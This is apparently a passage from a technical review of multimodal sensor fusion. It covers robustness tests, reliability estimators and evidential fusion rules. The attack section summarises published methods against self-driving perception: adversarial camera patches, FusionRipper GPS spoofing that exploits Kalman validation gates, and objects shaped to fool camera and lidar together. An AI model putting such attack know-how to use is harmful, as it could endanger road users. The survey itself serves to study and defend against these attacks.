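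The networks are Conformers, which combine attention with convolution, and they join sound and video features end to end. They were trained on 100,000 hours of YouTube clips and tested on another 550 hours. The table gives their word error rates, in percent, when background voices are as loud as the speaker.

| Training | Full video | Every second frame missing | No video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 33.5 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
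| Sound and video | 25.0 | 25.9 | 35.5 |
| Whole videos dropped at random | 24.3 | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| Single frames dropped at random | 27.6 | 27.6 | 32.5 |
| Cascade | 26.1 | 28.7 | 31.1 |

With ordinary training, video cuts the errors by a quarter, but the network does worse than sound alone when the video is missing. Dropping whole videos during training solves this problem for this design and also improves recognition from sound. Dropping single frames doesn't work as well. A network trained that way makes fewer errors when an eighth of the frames are missing (26.5%) than with the full video, so it fails the second requirement. It also almost never trains without video, because even if training removes 90% of frames at random, the chance of losing all 512 in a clip is about 4 in 10²⁴.

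Dropout is less reliable in other designs. Chang and colleagues also tested a Conformer that joins the streams by attention, this time with clean sound. Its error rate was 17.3% when trained on sound alone. When trained with video as well, its error rate was 19.2% with the video present and 98.3% without it. Dropping whole videos during training reduced the error rate without video to 20.1%, still higher than that of the model trained on sound alone.

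The cascade was the only method to pass in every design and at every noise level. It has an audio network with an audio-visual network on top, and frames without video skip the audio-visual network. However, it can be less accurate when the video is good, as in the table. *Conformers are All You Need for Visual Speech Recognition* (2023) applied the same kinds of test to a Conformer with a different video encoder, trained with the video missing half the time. The model passed them all on recordings of TED talks with moderate noise.

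The cascade can pass these tests only if a separate face tracker detects when the video is missing, because that determines which path the cascade uses. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test blur or jitter. If a hand covers the speaker's mouth and the tracker still finds a face, the cascade will treat the video as good. Movellan and Mineiro simulated a similar fault in 1998 with a grey patch, and a test with blank video can't show whether modern networks handle it any better.

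### Visible and thermal images of pedestrians

Pedestrian detectors that pair a visible camera with a thermal one face misalignment even when both cameras work properly. According to *Strip-Fusion* (2026), the cameras are usually in slightly different places and often differ in resolution and field of view. Most detectors are built for "weakly aligned" image pairs, which don't match pixel for pixel but are close enough for reasonable detection.

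A fixed correction can't remove the offset between the images, because the offset depends on distance. Suppose the cameras are 10 centimetres apart and an object one metre wide spans 1,000 pixels at a distance of one metre. The offset is then 2.5 pixels for a pedestrian at 40 metres and 20 pixels for one at 5 metres. Shifting one image to match the distant pedestrian leaves the near one 17.5 pixels out of place, which is more than two cells in a network whose finest feature cells are 8 pixels wide. With 32-pixel cells, the error would be less than one cell, but the pedestrian at 40 metres is only about 12 pixels wide and would be hard to make out.

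The offset also affects the training labels. If people draw one box for both images, it is in the wrong place in at least one of them, and the network is trained on that error. *DOD-SA* (2025) describes two groups of methods that learn to correct the offsets, one using boxes drawn separately in each image and the other using boxes from a single image. Separate boxes record the offset directly, but people have to label each object twice.

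*Strip-Fusion* instead uses separate detection heads for visible and thermal images and matches their detections afterwards. As in late fusion, the offset between the images can still be seen, but the software must again determine which detections have a common source. For example, a visible box and a thermal box 17 pixels apart could be one person or two.

Visible images are poor at night, when thermal contrast is often good, so a network can learn to rely on the thermal image whenever the visible one is dark. On a hot night, when the thermal image loses its contrast, the network can then miss pedestrians even if streetlights make them show up in the visible image.

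An overall score can easily hide the failure. As an invented example, suppose 95% of the night images in a test come from cool nights, when the network finds 90% of pedestrians. The other 5% come from hot nights, when it finds 30% but the visible camera alone would find 70%. The network finds 87% overall, and would find 89% if it used only the visible camera on hot nights. A 40-point loss on hot nights lowers the overall score by only two points. Designers need separate results for hot nights and for well-lit streets, because splitting the data into day and night would not reveal the problem.

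### Damage is not the same as disagreement

Nearly all of these tests start with recordings in which the sensors agree and then damage one or both streams. The right answer is always the one in the original recording, so a network can do well by relying on whichever stream is still intact. This doesn't work when both streams are clean but disagree, as with the siren on an empty street or the advertisement on the back of a bus. The network then has to infer what would explain both readings.

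The training data may also exclude such cases on purpose. Chang and colleagues used software to discard YouTube clips in which the lips didn't match the sound. That is sensible for learning to read lips, but it removes dubbed films and voice-overs, where the model should ignore the face even though it is clearly visible.

The frozen frames in MultiCorrupt come closest to a conflict between clean sensor streams. A frozen image is sharp but out of date, so it doesn't match a current lidar scan wherever something has moved. At the strongest setting, which freezes frames 60% of the time, BEVFusion's detection score falls from 0.703 to 0.468. Some of that drop would occur without any conflict, because a frozen lidar scan is also out of date for a lidar-only detector. SB-BEVFusion scores 0.471, despite being trained to handle the loss of either sensor.

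## Estimating which sensor to trust at the moment of use

In traditional fusion rules, a variance or a discount represents how much to trust each sensor, and engineers usually fix that number in advance. A network could instead estimate it for every input, so that the camera counts for less when its lens is dirty. Training such a network is difficult because driving datasets contain boxes around pedestrians but no labels for how reliable the camera was at the time. The designs below differ mainly in what they use in place of reliability labels.

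### Learned gates

The simplest design is a learned gate. From the current input, part of the network computes a number g between 0 and 1 and uses it to weight the features:

$$f = g\, f_{\text{camera}} + (1-g)\, f_{\text{lidar}}$$

Training adjusts the gate and the rest of the network together to reduce the error in the final output, with no separate target for the gate. Researchers had reported inconsistent gate weights by 2019. One likely reason is that scenes where the sensors agree don't determine g, just as they didn't determine the fixed weights in the small distance network. Later layers can also undo the gate's effect. A gate of 0.2 followed by a weight of 5 passes on the camera's features at the same strength as a gate of 0.5 followed by a weight of 2, so a low g doesn't necessarily mean that the camera is unreliable.

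Gates can also make modality dominance worse. Training multiplies the correction to each encoder by that sensor's weight, so at g = 0.9 the multiplier for the camera encoder is nine times as large as the one for the lidar encoder. The lidar features then improve slowly, which favours the camera further. *Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proof that badly designed input-dependent weighting can have this effect.

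They built a more elaborate gate for classifiers with several "views", which can be different sensors or different sets of features computed from one image. A router receives all the views and weights the branches that process them. On four datasets, a branch's average weight correlated well with its accuracy, at almost 0.8, but its weight on an individual input had a correlation of only 0.18 with whether it was right. The router had mostly learned which branches are better in general, which fixed weights could also have expressed.

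### Sending each object to one branch

*SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) gives the choice of sensor its own training target. Its detector has three branches, which use camera features, lidar features or both. For each candidate object, a router combines the features around the object's position with a summary of the whole scene, and sends the object to the branch with the highest probability. A distant pedestrian with few lidar points can go to the camera branch while a van in the same frame goes to the lidar branch.

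The router's training data includes scenes in which one sensor's data has been deliberately damaged or removed, so the right branch is known. The target is the lidar branch when the camera data is damaged or missing, the camera branch when the lidar data is, and the combined branch when both are intact. During training only, the scene summary is also matched to short text descriptions of conditions such as weather and time of day. The table gives mAP on nuScenes in simulated weather.

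| Condition | BEVFusion | CMT | SARFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.685 | 0.703 | 0.711 |
| Snow | 0.628 | 0.635 | 0.648 |
| Rain | 0.661 | 0.626 | 0.697 |
| Fog | 0.541 | 0.614 | 0.692 |
| Strong sunlight | 0.644 | 0.663 | 0.683 |

The result in fog is impressive, with a loss of 0.019 compared with 0.089 for CMT, but it is less clear that the router caused it. Zhao and colleagues tested the parts of their system separately only on clean data, where a single combined branch scored 0.707, three branches with a router scored 0.708, and adding the scene summary raised this to 0.711. They don't report how the single branch performs in fog, so the gain there could come from another part of the design or training.

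They also report that most objects go to the camera branch when the lidar fails and to the lidar branch when the camera fails, which is the right behaviour. They claim the best results under these failures too, but give no accuracy figures for them.

The training target does not account for undamaged sensors that contradict each other. The router learns to choose the combined branch when both sensors are intact. Nothing in this training would lead it to choose differently for the advertisement on the back of a bus, where the camera detects a figure and the thermal imager detects a flat surface.

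### Measuring how far damage moves the camera's features

A finer target is how much a sensor's features change because of damage. *UP-Fuse* (Mohan, Drews and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to cameras in a network for panoptic segmentation, which labels every lidar point with its class and, for things like cars, the individual object it belongs to.

During training, they pass each image and a damaged copy through the same fixed encoder and measure the distance d between the two sets of features at each location. A small network learns to predict d from the damaged copy's features alone, because a car on the road has no clean copy to compare with. UP-Fuse then scales the camera features by the prediction:

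$$U = 1 - e^{-\hat d}, \qquad \tilde f_{\text{camera}} = (1-U)\, f_{\text{camera}} = e^{-\hat d} f_{\text{camera}}$$

The camera keeps 90% of its signal at a predicted distance of 0.1 and 5% at a distance of 3. This distance is from the camera's own clean features, not the lidar's, so a sharp image that contradicts the lidar should keep its influence.

*Perception Beyond the Visible*, a research statement by Mohan (2026), reports that UP-Fuse's panoptic quality drops by only 1.2 percentage points under sensor failure, compared with about 5 for a baseline called IAL. The full results are below, in percent. All the fused networks were trained with simulated camera failures.

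| Network | Lidar-only version | Camera and lidar | Fused, camera removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panoptic-FusionNet | 72.7 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| LCPS | 72.9 | 79.3 | 68.7 |
| IAL | 77.0 | 80.1 | 72.4 |
| UP-Fuse | 74.9 | 80.7 | 73.7 |

The drops of 1.2 and 4.6 points are relative to each network's own lidar-only version. The drops from the scores with both sensors are 7.0 and 7.7 points. Without a camera, UP-Fuse scores 1.3 points higher than IAL, but both score lower than IAL's lidar-only version. So all four networks show catastrophic fusion when the camera fails, and UP-Fuse has the mildest case.

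A test on clean data gives better evidence that the estimate itself helps. Adding damaged images to the training of an earlier version lowered its score from 79.6 to 78.9. Adding the uncertainty estimate then raised it to 80.7, apparently because the network no longer had to give every image less weight.

Mohan and colleagues also rotated the calibration between camera and lidar by up to 5°. UP-Fuse lost 4.4 points and IAL lost 8.3. They credit the uncertainty estimate for the smaller loss, but they trained it only on changes such as brightness, fog and noise, none of which moves the image. A misaligned image can still be sharp, and they don't report the estimated uncertainty under misalignment. The attention layer can collect camera features from neighbouring positions, which may explain at least part of the smaller loss.

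UP-Fuse protects only against bad cameras. It does not estimate lidar damage, and it uses lidar distances to place the camera features, so a lidar fault can spoil both streams.

### Networks that output evidence

Evidential networks try to obtain an uncertainty from ordinary training labels, without simulated damage. The last layer outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e_k for each of K classes. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Multi-View Classification*, train one such network per view and convert the evidence into the masses of evidence theory:

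$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k+1), \qquad b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad p_k = \frac{e_k+1}{S}$$

Here b_k is the belief in class k, u is the unassigned mass, and p_k is the class probability. Suppose the classes are pedestrian, vehicle and animal. With no evidence, u is 1. With 27 units of evidence for pedestrian, S is 30, the belief in pedestrian is 0.9 and u is 0.1. But u is also 0.1 with nine units for each class, even though the evidence then favors no class, because u depends only on the total amount of evidence.

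For a training example whose correct class is y, the loss is

$$L = \psi(S) - \psi(e_y+1) + \lambda\,\text{KL}\big[\text{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\text{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big]$$

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm for large values. The first two terms reward evidence for the correct class. The last term compares two Dirichlet distributions, which are distributions over the class probabilities. The list α̃ contains e_k + 1 for each wrong class and 1 for the correct class, so the term is zero only when the wrong classes have no evidence. Training increases λ gradually, and it applies the loss to each view separately and to the fused result.

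To fuse the views, Han and colleagues use Dempster's rule, with mass only on single classes and on the full set. (The complete rule would need up to 2^K masses, as *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion* (2022), a later version, points out.) With C for the conflict, the rule is

$$b_k = \frac{(b_k^1+u^1)(b_k^2+u^2)-u^1u^2}{1-C}, \qquad u = \frac{u^1u^2}{1-C}$$

where the superscripts number the views. Dividing the first formula by the second and multiplying by K gives the fused evidence:

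$$e_k = e_k^1 + e_k^2 + \frac{e_k^1 e_k^2}{K}$$

Evidence is never negative, so adding a view can never raise the uncertainty u. If a thermal imager has 27 units of evidence for pedestrian and a camera has 27 for vehicle, the fused result has 27 for each, and u falls from 0.1 to 0.053. The class probabilities do show the conflict, at 49% each, but u nearly halves even though the sensors contradict each other.

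The experiments didn't test this case. On Scene15, a set of photographs of indoor and outdoor places, the method classified 67.7% correctly from three views and between 55.7% and 64.4% with one view removed. Random noise in half the views reduced its accuracy less than it did for the comparison methods, and u was higher for noisy inputs. But a noisy view tends to provide little evidence for any class, while a view that clearly shows the wrong thing provides a lot of evidence for the wrong class. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) lists the assumption of consistent views as a limitation of this kind of fusion.

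### When the views contradict each other

Xu, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning*, object that fusing a conflicting view shouldn't make a system more certain. Their rule averages the evidence instead of adding it, which gives

$$e_k = \frac{e_k^1+e_k^2}{2}, \qquad u = \frac{2u^1u^2}{u^1+u^2}$$

Together, the thermal imager and camera above now produce 13.5 units for pedestrian and 13.5 for vehicle, and u stays at 0.1. That is better than 0.053, but u would also be 0.1 if both had favoured pedestrian. The formula for u contains only the two views' uncertainties, much as the fused variance in inverse-variance weighting contains only the sensors' variances. Xu and colleagues say they prove that uncertainty rises for conflicting inputs, but their proposition is only that it rises when the added view is less certain than the first.

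They do define a measure of conflict, which is half the total difference between the two lists of class probabilities, multiplied by (1 − u¹)(1 − u²). It is 0.73 in the example and zero when the views agree. But they use it as a training penalty, to make the branches agree on normal data, and leave it out of the fusion rule.

They trained on normal data, then created conflict in the test set by adding random noise to some examples and replacing one view in others with data from a different class. The table gives the percentage classified correctly on normal data and then on the conflicting test set.

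| Dataset | Views | Han and colleagues' method | Xu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 2 | 92.8 → 90.2 | 95.4 → 92.4 |
| CUB (birds) | 2 | 90.6 → 73.4 | 98.5 → 76.5 |
| HMDB (human actions) | 2 | 65.2 → 47.2 | 90.8 → 70.8 |
| PIE (faces) | 3 | 91.9 → 61.7 | 94.7 → 84.0 |
| Scene15 (places) | 3 | 67.7 → 42.3 | 76.2 → 57.0 |
| HandWritten (digits) | 6 | 98.5 → 92.8 | 99.4 → 94.4 |

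The newer method scored higher on every conflicting set. But conflict lowered its score by more than the older method's when there were two views, and by less only when there were three or more. This is what you would expect from voting, because when only two views disagree, there is no majority to indicate which is wrong. Six datasets are too few to confirm this explanation, especially as the two methods also differ in their training loss. Only CUB, which pairs photographs with text, has views from different sources. The others use several sets of features computed from the same picture or video.

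Xu and colleagues show that the uncertainty rises with random noise, but they don't show how it changes when a view has been replaced.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Conflict-aware Evidential Framework for Reliable Sleep Stage Classification*, raise the opposite complaint. They classify sleep from electrodes that record brain activity and eye movements. If both views favour the same stage, with uncertainties of 0.3 and 0.8, averaging the evidence gives 0.436, so a second opinion that agrees makes the system less certain. Their rule mixes two formulas according to the degree of conflict C:

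$$u = C\,\frac{2u^1u^2}{u^1+u^2} + (1-C)\,u^1u^2$$

Agreement now gives 0.24. For the thermal imager and camera, u is 0.01 if they agree completely and 0.1 if they conflict completely, so conflict does raise u under this rule, but never above the larger of the two views' own values. Two confident but incompatible sensors therefore produce a result about as confident as either, even though at least one must be wrong.

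### What the uncertainty measures

All of these rules assume that each view's u is accurate, but the loss doesn't compare u with a correct value, because the labels contain only the correct class. With three classes and all the evidence e on the correct one, the loss is 1/(e + 1) + 1/(e + 2). It is 0.24 at 7 units of evidence and 0.07 at 27, and it keeps falling as e grows. How much evidence the network assigns to a familiar scene therefore depends partly on how long it trained and how its parameters were constrained.

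Zhang and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2024 paper, make the related criticism that separately trained branches can have different evidence scales, so their uncertainties aren't comparable. In a small experiment, changing only the depth of a branch changed its uncertainty for the same input. Suppose the thermal branch typically outputs 27 units of evidence and the camera branch 3, only because of their designs. If the thermal evidence supports pedestrian and the camera evidence supports vehicle, averaging them gives an 81% probability of a pedestrian. The probability should be 50% if each branch is right half the time when they conflict.

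The proposed remedy is the router described earlier, which weights the branches without comparing their uncertainties. On average, its accuracy was 0.91 points higher than that of the best alternative that rescales each branch on held-out data. The router addresses the problem of comparing branches, but the doubt about u itself remains because every branch still trains on the same kind of evidential loss, without the penalty on wrong classes.

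In their results, the whole family of methods is poorly calibrated. Expected calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Averaged over eight datasets, it is 18 for the router, 27 for the next best method, 40 for Han and colleagues' method and 61 for Xu and colleagues'. On handwritten digits, Xu and colleagues' method was right 98% of the time with a calibration error of 65, so its stated confidence must have averaged only about 33%.

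The 1 that the formulas add for every class probably causes part of this underconfidence. With the 68 people in the PIE dataset, a network needs about 1,270 units of evidence for one person before its confidence can reach 95%. A car can't use a confidence score that is nearly as low for a clear view as for a doubtful one.

Those figures come from ordinary test sets, where the views mostly agree. Xu and colleagues report only accuracy for the swapped views, so their work leaves calibration under real conflict unmeasured. An overall figure can hide poor calibration when sensors conflict. If that happens in 2% of cases, and the system then reports 90% confidence but is right half the time, the overall calibration error rises by at most 0.8 percentage points.

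### An estimator that is itself trained

In all these methods, the reliability estimator is another trained network, so it may fail on the same unfamiliar inputs as the detector it is supposed to protect. A second estimator to check the first would have the same weakness.

Traditional rules have a similar problem. An error rate measured by day is unreliable at night, and no rule includes a test for every assumption it depends on. But an engineer can check where a stated variance came from, which is much harder with a learned one.

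The regress does little harm when damaged input is easier to recognise than to interpret. For example, a network can detect that an image is black without finding the pedestrian in it. In UP-Fuse, the correlation between predicted and actual feature changes was 0.96 for a missing camera image, but only 0.64 for altered colours.

UP-Fuse also did well on a real change of conditions, from day to night. Mohan and colleagues retrained the networks on daytime scenes and tested them on 15 night scenes. UP-Fuse scored 64.3, compared with 64.2 for its lidar-only version, while IAL scored 2.1 points below its own lidar-only version. Some of the training images for UP-Fuse's estimator had been recoloured to match photographs taken in the dark, and at least on this small test, that artificial darkness was enough to prepare it for real night scenes.

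A wrong estimate is also tolerable if it errs towards distrust and the remaining sensor is good enough. If UP-Fuse discarded a good camera, it should do about as well as its lidar-only version, a loss of about six points. But nothing in its training ensures that it will predict a large distance for unfamiliar features.

The regress is most dangerous when the estimator and the detector use the same features. Suppose a smear on the lens hides a pedestrian, and the encoder produces the same features for the smeared patch as for clean, empty road. The estimator receives only those features, so it must give the patch the same high trust as clean road. More training of the estimator can't help, because the encoder has already removed the difference. This is a common-mode failure inside the software. A check that uses other evidence, such as a known mark that should always be visible to the camera,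 could still detect the smear.

Tests on familiar damage can hide the problem. Suppose an estimator misses 10% of bad images when the kind of damage is familiar and 80% when it isn't. Detectors tend to fail in unfamiliar conditions, and if those conditions account for nine in ten of the detector's errors, the estimator misses 73% of the bad images that lead to errors.

A fairer test would leave one kind of damage out of the estimator's training. Mohan and colleagues report correlations for five kinds, all of which are in their training list, and Zhao and colleagues don't say which kinds they simulated. Zhang and colleagues come closer by multiplying each view's features by a random factor between 0.05 and 0.99. Their router had the highest accuracy in nine of ten such tests. But on LandUse, one of the five datasets, its accuracy fell from 80% to about 65%, while that of Xu and colleagues'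 rule, which has no router, fell from 66% to about 56%.

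## Attacks that exploit fusion

Weather and faults damage sensors without any aim, but an attacker can search for the input that a system handles worst. Engineers often describe sensor fusion as a defence against this, and the argument goes like this:

1. To mislead a fused system, an attacker must fool every sensor it uses.
2. Fooling several sensors at once is much harder than fooling one.
3. Fusion therefore protects against attacks.

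In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue more carefully that if at least one sensor is not under attack, some possible fusion rule could rely on that sensor and get the right answer. That is true, but a car runs one particular rule, which would need a way to identify the sensor to rely on.

The evidence on this argument is limited. *SoK* reviews 48 studies of attacks on the perception of self-driving cars, only a few of which target fusion.

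### Changing only the camera image

Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, tested whether an attacker has to fool every sensor. They attacked six camera-lidar detectors by adding a patch to the camera images and leaving the lidar data correct. They optimised the patch's pattern to lower the network's confidence in what it detects.

They first mapped which parts of the image most influenced each network. In four networks, it was the objects themselves. In the other two, both called BEVFusion but built by different groups, the whole scene mattered, including empty road. The table gives mAP on selected nuScenes scenes for a patch on the road, and the network's confidence in the patched object for a patch on one object.

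| Network | Patch on the road (mAP) | Patch on the object (confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion (PKU) | 0.824 → 0.353 | 0.712 → 0.168 |
| BEVFusion (MIT) | 0.886 → 0.553 | 0.714 → 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 → 0.759 | 0.655 → 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 → 0.808 | 0.658 → 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 → 0.862 | 0.894 → 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 → 0.716 | 0.734 → 0.177 |
| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 0.519 → 0.514 | 0.955 → 0.095 |

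A patch on the object worked against all six fusion detectors. It reduced their confidence by 79% on average, compared with 90% for the camera-only detector, so correct lidar data helped only a little. TransFusion was unaffected by the patch on the road but lost the most confidence when the patch was on the object, so resistance to one attack does not reliably predict resistance to another.

In the earlier tests with missing sensors, TransFusion lost only about 8% of its mAP without its cameras. Confidence in one object and mAP over a whole dataset are different measures, but the comparison suggests that a false image can do more harm than no image. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* found that networks that combine cameras with radar are also sensitive to the camera, even under ordinary blur.

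### A filter that rejects the true position

Traditional fusion can fail in the same way. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) studied the software that Baidu's Apollo driving system used to locate the car. The software combined satellite positioning, motion sensors and lidar scans matched to a stored map, using a Kalman filter with a validation gate. The attack was GPS spoofing, in which someone transmits false satellite signals so that the receiver calculates a wrong position.

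Using a four-minute recorded drive, Shen and colleagues searched for the most harmful false positions in each ten-second period. In 76% of the periods, even these shifted the filter's estimate by less than 0.9 metres, the distance needed to leave a local road. The gate limited the effect of each false position, and the lidar supplied five corrections for every satellite reading. In synthetic data without sensor noise, the largest shift was under 8 centimetres.

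But in 14% of the periods the shift exceeded two metres and grew exponentially. These were mostly periods when the filter's own uncertainty or the uncertainty reported by the lidar was high. Under the Kalman gain formula, a reading moves the estimate further when the filter's prediction is more uncertain. Suppose satellite positions have a stated standard deviation of 0.2 metres. If the prediction's standard deviation is 0.1 metres, a satellite reading moves the estimate 20% of the way to the reading. If it is 0.4 metres, the estimate moves 80% of the way.

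The gate then makes the error permanent, because it also rejects correct readings when the prediction is wrong. If the prediction and the lidar each have a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, a 95% gate rejects any lidar position more than 0.55 metres from the prediction. Once the false signals have pulled the estimate further than that from the true position, the filter discards even accurate lidar positions and follows the false source. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

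They designed an attack, FusionRipper, that waits for such a period before exploiting it. Given two minutes on each of six recorded drives, it shifted the estimate far enough that the error would take the vehicle off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. These rates come from the best of 180 combinations of settings for each drive. With settings chosen in advance, the average success rates were 84.2% and 80.7%. Random false positions succeeded less than 4% of the time on the one drive where they were tried, so the filter does protect against a crude attack.

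Five of the six drives came without the map that the lidar software needs, so Shen and colleagues gave the filter the true position as its lidar reading. Lidar alone would have had no error in these tests, but the fused estimate left the road, which is catastrophic fusion under a rule that can be written in three lines.

Newer work suggests that the problem persists. In *The Ghost Navigator* (2025), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues revisited fused positioning in cars that were cruising, pulling away from a standstill or turning. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) notes that many small shifts in one direction are much harder to detect than a large jump. According to *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026), a sophisticated attacker can evade fusion filters entirely if the false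 track fits the car's motion and the road network.

### One object that fools two sensors

Fooling two sensors is much harder than fooling one if each requires a separate attack, but a single cause that affects both removes this advantage, as in any common-mode failure.

Cao and colleagues used an object's shape as that cause, because shape affects both the camera image and the pattern of lidar points. They optimised the shapes of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, until neither the camera network nor the lidar network detected them. The cone looked slightly worn or broken. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the car's software.

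The attack targeted the fusion algorithms in Apollo and in Autoware, another open-source driving system. Both systems use hand-written rules to merge the detections from their camera and lidar networks. When the attack succeeded, neither network detected the object, so the rules had no conflict to resolve. The attack succeeded more than 91% of the time on 100 recorded KITTI scenes for each of three types of object. Objects optimised against one fusion algorithm also fooled others about 75% of the time, so an attacker may not need to know which one a car uses.

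In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) made camera and lidar data agree on an object that doesn't exist. They pasted a car or pedestrian into recorded KITTI images and added matching lidar points. The detector accepted the false object in 342 of 400 scenes (85.5%).

That is weaker evidence against fusion than it seems, because Khan and Hasan didn't test what happens when only the lidar data is false. The detector was built on PointPillars, a network designed for lidar points. Lidar points copied from a real car would probably fool a lidar-only detector too, so the added image may have made little difference. Khan and Hasan also assumed that an attacker could produce both false signals at the same place and moment, and they describe doing so as future work.

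### Checking one sensor against another

A cross-sensor consistency check compares two sources and raises an alarm when they differ by too much, so the car can stop. A validation gate makes a similar comparison, but it discards a reading that fails and lets the car drive on.

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, built such a check, called LD³, against attacks like FusionRipper. It compares the fused position with the car's position in the lane, which a camera measures from the painted lines. The positioning filter doesn't use those lines, so a false satellite signal can't affect both positions. When they disagree, the car stops in its lane.

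On recorded drives, LD³ detected every attack before the car would have touched a lane line, and it raised no false alarms. It can't work where there are no lane lines, such as at junctions, but only 15 of 1,813 attacks succeeded in such places. Even an attacker who knew about LD³ and tried to stay below its threshold could not push the car far enough to succeed.

An older kind of check, designed for drones and small robots, predicts a vehicle's motion from its control commands. The LD³ paper adapted this check to cars, where it raised so many false alarms that it did little better than guessing. Cars are harder to model at speed and on bends, and errors that would be harmless for a drone can take a car out of its lane.

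Any threshold is a compromise between false alarms and late or missed detections. Suppose two healthy sources typically differ by 0.1 metres, with independent, normally distributed errors, and the software compares them ten times a second. An alarm set at 0.3 metres, about where a car on a local road touches the lane line, would go off by mistake every 37 seconds on average. An alarm set at 0.5 metres would do so only about once in 48 hours of driving, but it would detect a lasting false shift of 0.2 metres more slowly. Detection would take more than a minute on average, compared with usually less than a second at 0.3 metres. Even at 0.5 metres, a fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would make about 200 needless stops daily. Averaging the difference over several seconds reduces false alarms but gives an attacker more time.

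A few drives without false alarms don't rule out such rates. A check that raised none in ten hours could still have a true rate as high as one every 3.3 hours, at 95% confidence.

Comparing two sources can't reveal an attack that deceives both consistently. LD³'s designers exclude simultaneous attacks on positioning and lane detection because they consider such attacks too difficult at present. Their defence therefore assumes that an attacker can't fool both sources at once, an assumption that Cao and colleagues disproved for cameras and lidar. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in its check, which compares radio messages from other vehicles with what a car's sensors detect. The paper suggests adding hardware that verifies each sensor's output, or using sensors that an attacker can't fool by the same means.

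Such checks are better suited to the patch attacks by Cheng and colleagues, because the lidar data still contains the pedestrian. But a network that mixes the streams early has no separate lidar detection to compare with the camera's. Designers would have to run a second detector on lidar alone and decide how to handle disagreements that aren't caused by an attack.

### From recordings to real cars

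These studies range from edited recordings to a full-size vehicle.

| Study | Recorded data | Simulated driving | Physical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues (2020) | At least 97% left the road | No collision rate reported | None |
| Cao and colleagues (2021) | Over 91% success | 100 collisions in 100 runs | 85–90% success in miniature |
| Cheng and colleagues (2023) | Confidence 0.728 → 0.156 | Attack also tested | Confidence 0.672 → 0.217, using new photographs |
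| LD³ (2023), a defence | All attacks detected | Consistent with recordings | Stopped a full-size vehicle in its lane |
| Khan and Hasan (2026) | 85.5% success | None | None |

Recorded data contains real sensor noise, which the take-over effect depends on, but the recorded car can't react to the attack. A simulated car can react, and in Cao and colleagues' simulation, Apollo hit the altered cone in every run and never hit a normal one. But a simulator generates the sensor data from a model, and a real car may also have separate emergency braking that would prevent some of the collisions.

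The physical tests were limited. Cao and colleagues drove a car with a real lidar past their printed object, and the software failed to detect it in 107 of 108 frames, but they tested the camera and lidar together only in miniature. Cheng and colleagues photographed three pedestrians on a closed road with a camera on a tripod, then combined the photographs with lidar data from an older recording of a similar scene. For lidar alone, *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) found that attacks designed in simulation also worked in the real world.

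The strongest evidence from a moving vehicle comes from the LD³ tests on a car-sized development chassis. The attack steered the chassis out of its lane when the check was off, and the researchers had to stop it by hand, but with the check on it stopped in the middle of the lane.

One working attack disproves the claim that an attacker must fool every sensor. However, these success rates don't apply directly to current robotaxis, because the researchers attacked particular versions of open software, and companies may use other sensors, newer networks and unpublished checks. Before publishing the 2020 attack, Shen and colleagues warned 29 companies that were developing or testing self-driving cars. According to Synced (2021), 17 had begun to investigate and one had started work on a fix.

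## When a general-purpose model is shown one thing and told or played another

A car's detector uses a fixed set of sensors for one task, but a multimodal language model accepts whatever images, recordings and text a user supplies, and these can easily contradict each other. For example, a user might attach a recording in which a manager sets a meeting for 9 a.m. and write in the prompt that it starts at 8.

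### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, usually short pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers and repeatedly predicts the next token. For a picture, an encoder turns each small patch into a list of numbers, and a small network called a projector converts that list to the format the model uses for words. Sound goes through its own encoder and projector in short slices. *CAD* (2026) describes recent models that arrange sound and video tokens along a shared timeline, so that each slice of sound sits near the frame it accompanied. Other models put all the video tokens before the sound tokens.

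Each layer then updates every token using the tokens before it. Leaving out several details, token i changes from h_i to

$$h_i' = h_i + \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,W h_j, \qquad \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij} = 1$$

where W is a learned matrix and the attention weights a depend on the contents of the tokens. The sum runs over picture, sound and text tokens alike, and no term represents how far to trust the camera or the microphone. Any preference between sources is spread across many layers, and training alone determines it.

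Ordinary training examples give little information about that preference. Ma and Lin (2026) point out in *Seeing What Should Be Heard* that a model asked to name the instrument playing in a clip can often do so from the picture, and that it earns the same reward as if it had used the audio.

### Naming a sound while watching something else

In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) built a test called MMA-Bench from 658 short YouTube clips that show the object making the sound. They made a second copy of each clip with the sound from a different clip, so a church bell might be paired with the sound of barking. They then asked each model what the clip showed and what it sounded like. Each question is about either the picture or the sound, so it has a right answer even when the two disagree. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with matching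 sound, then with mismatched sound.

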